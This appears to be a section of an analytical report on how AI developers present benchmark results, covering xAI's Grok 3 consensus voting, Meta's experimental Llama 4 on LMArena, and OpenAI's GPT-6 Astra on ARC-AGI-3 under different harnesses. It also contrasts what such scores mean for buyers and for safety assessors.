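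xAI repeated OpenAI's comparison of its own best configuration with rivals' ordinary ones. It was more open about the method, since it named the vote and the number of samples, which OpenAI has never done for FrontierMath. A reader who knew what "cons@64" meant could see the problem at once.

Customers could also use Grok 3 soon after the announcement by pressing a "Think" button. xAI did not mention a way for them to get a 64-sample vote, so the 77.3% score was probably closer to the performance they would get. That score was still provisional because both models were in training.

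### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes are used to give each model a rating like those in chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o.

The rating belonged to a different version of Maverick from the one people could download. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version". The model's name on LMArena ended in "Experimental", but according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not tell visitors that the results were not from the freely available model.

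LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to its leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released Maverick was in 32nd place on 12 April. Many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating, so the drop in rank makes the difference in rating look larger than it was.

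Meta told the technology site The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice president for generative AI, also denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which was a different accusation. A model can do well on LMArena without being trained on test questions, since a friendlier style may be enough to win votes.

Testing many versions can also raise a rating by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models, under code names, on LMArena's main leaderboard and 16 more on its leaderboard for image tasks. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average. The versions surely differed in quality, so some of the best one's lead would have been real.

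Like OpenAI with o3, Meta advertised a score from a model it did not release. Meta's announcement was arguably more misleading, because it came on the day Meta released a different model under nearly the same name, while OpenAI had no product called o3 in December. But Meta described the tested model as experimental right beside the score, and LMArena could test the released model within days.

LMArena has since changed its rules. Its leaderboard now lists only models that the public can use (LMArena, 2025). If people voted on a model before its release, LMArena marks the rating as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. The new votes remove the luck that inflates a rating when a company picks its highest-rated version. Companies may still test several versions in private and choose the one that voters like best.

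### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC Prize test, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the goal and rules, and scores higher by using fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the results on the semi-private games and the total costs (rounded here to the nearest $100).

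| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

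The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and carry them forward, but the model loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps that reasoning, and when the conversation grows too long, it compresses the earlier part instead of cutting it off.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher, and cost less to run, with the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs, which used OpenAI's features, took 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model did not have to work out the game again at every turn.

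OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex both use the features. On this view, the Standard harness tests the model without a memory that it has in normal use.

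The argument is good if the scores are meant to show what customers get. ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses serve different purposes. A common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores and labels each one.

OpenAI reported its result less carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraph and again in a table, beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but does not mention the 62.7%. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance".

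The comparison with Sol is unfair because Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher. OpenAI also knew from its July experiment that Sol did far better with the two settings, though only on the public games. The comparison with Opus 5 has the same fault. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

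The Next Web admits that it had published the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat, but its headline overcorrects. The same two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, so a good harness was not enough without a better model.

OpenAI's published reply addressed a related complaint, that it had changed several scores in the launch post after publishing it. It told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. This variation can't explain all the changes. One of Sol's scores on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because OpenAI had used a reasoning level it does not sell. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into restoring the old figure.

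Astra's launch repeated the main fault of the FrontierMath announcement by comparing a best-case score with other models' ordinary ones. It was otherwise much better, because ARC Prize published both scores and their costs the same day, the higher score did not depend on extra spending, and any developer with access to the model could turn on the two settings. Customers who read "99.9%" had a reasonable chance of getting that performance, which was never true of o3's 25.2%.

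ARC Prize's policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, and according to its leaderboard notes, it shows only systems below that limit. All twelve Astra runs in the test cost more. In 2024 ARC Prize kept o3-preview's 1,024-sample run off the leaderboard for exceeding the limit, and it has not explained why Astra is an exception.

### Scores for buyers and scores for safety assessors

Someone choosing a model needs to know how the released version scores at its actual price. In ARC Prize's results, the released o3 solved 60.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks at $0.50 per task. With 6 samples, o3-preview solved 75.7% at about $26 per task by the latest estimate, which is about 15 percentage points more at about 50 times the cost.

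Whether that is worth paying depends on the alternative. Suppose a buyer can easily recognise a wrong answer, and pays a person $5 to solve each puzzle the model gets wrong. The average cost per puzzle is then

released o3: $0.50 + 0.392 × $5 = $2.46

o3-preview: $26 + 0.243 × $5 = $27.22

Paying people to solve everything would cost $5. Using the lower-scoring model would reduce the cost to $2.50, while using the higher-scoring one would raise it to more than $25.

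The high-compute scores of December 2024 were more useful for assessing whether a model could be dangerous. A criminal group or a government may be willing to spend much more per task than an ordinary customer, and a dangerous ability that is expensive today may soon be cheap. GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than eight months later, scored 25% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's ordinary single-attempt test. The problem sets were not identical, but anyone who had dismissed o3's 25.2% as unobtainable would have underestimated the models on sale by autumn 2025.

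Outsiders can also improve a model's results after its release. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a scaffold by the developer Poetiq raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. A safety assessment based only on the product as sold would have missed this improvement.

A pass@n score is misleading for a customer who cannot tell which of the n answers is right. But an attacker trying to break into a computer can run each attempt and see whether it works. For such tasks, pass@n is a better guide to the danger than a single-attempt score.

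OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. On another hacking test, ExploitBench, it scored 100% without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to the product. The version on sale refuses to write the exploits this test requires, so the 100% score is of little use to a buyer. A safety assessor needs it because safeguards can fail and someone might steal the model.

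A high-compute score is a lower bound on what a model can do, though such scores are often called upper bounds. More compute or a better scaffold might raise the score again. A safety assessor therefore needs to know how much compute the tester used and whether the score was still rising when the tester stopped.

The UK's AI Security Institute published this information in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, which gives the budget of 10 million tokens per attempt and shows how scores changed as models used more of it. ARC Prize also states a budget, a cap of $10,000, but a budget for a whole test is harder to interpret than one for each task. On the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the cap would allow $100 a task, which is enough for o3-preview's 6-sample run at the latest estimate of its cost but far too little for the 1,024-sample run.
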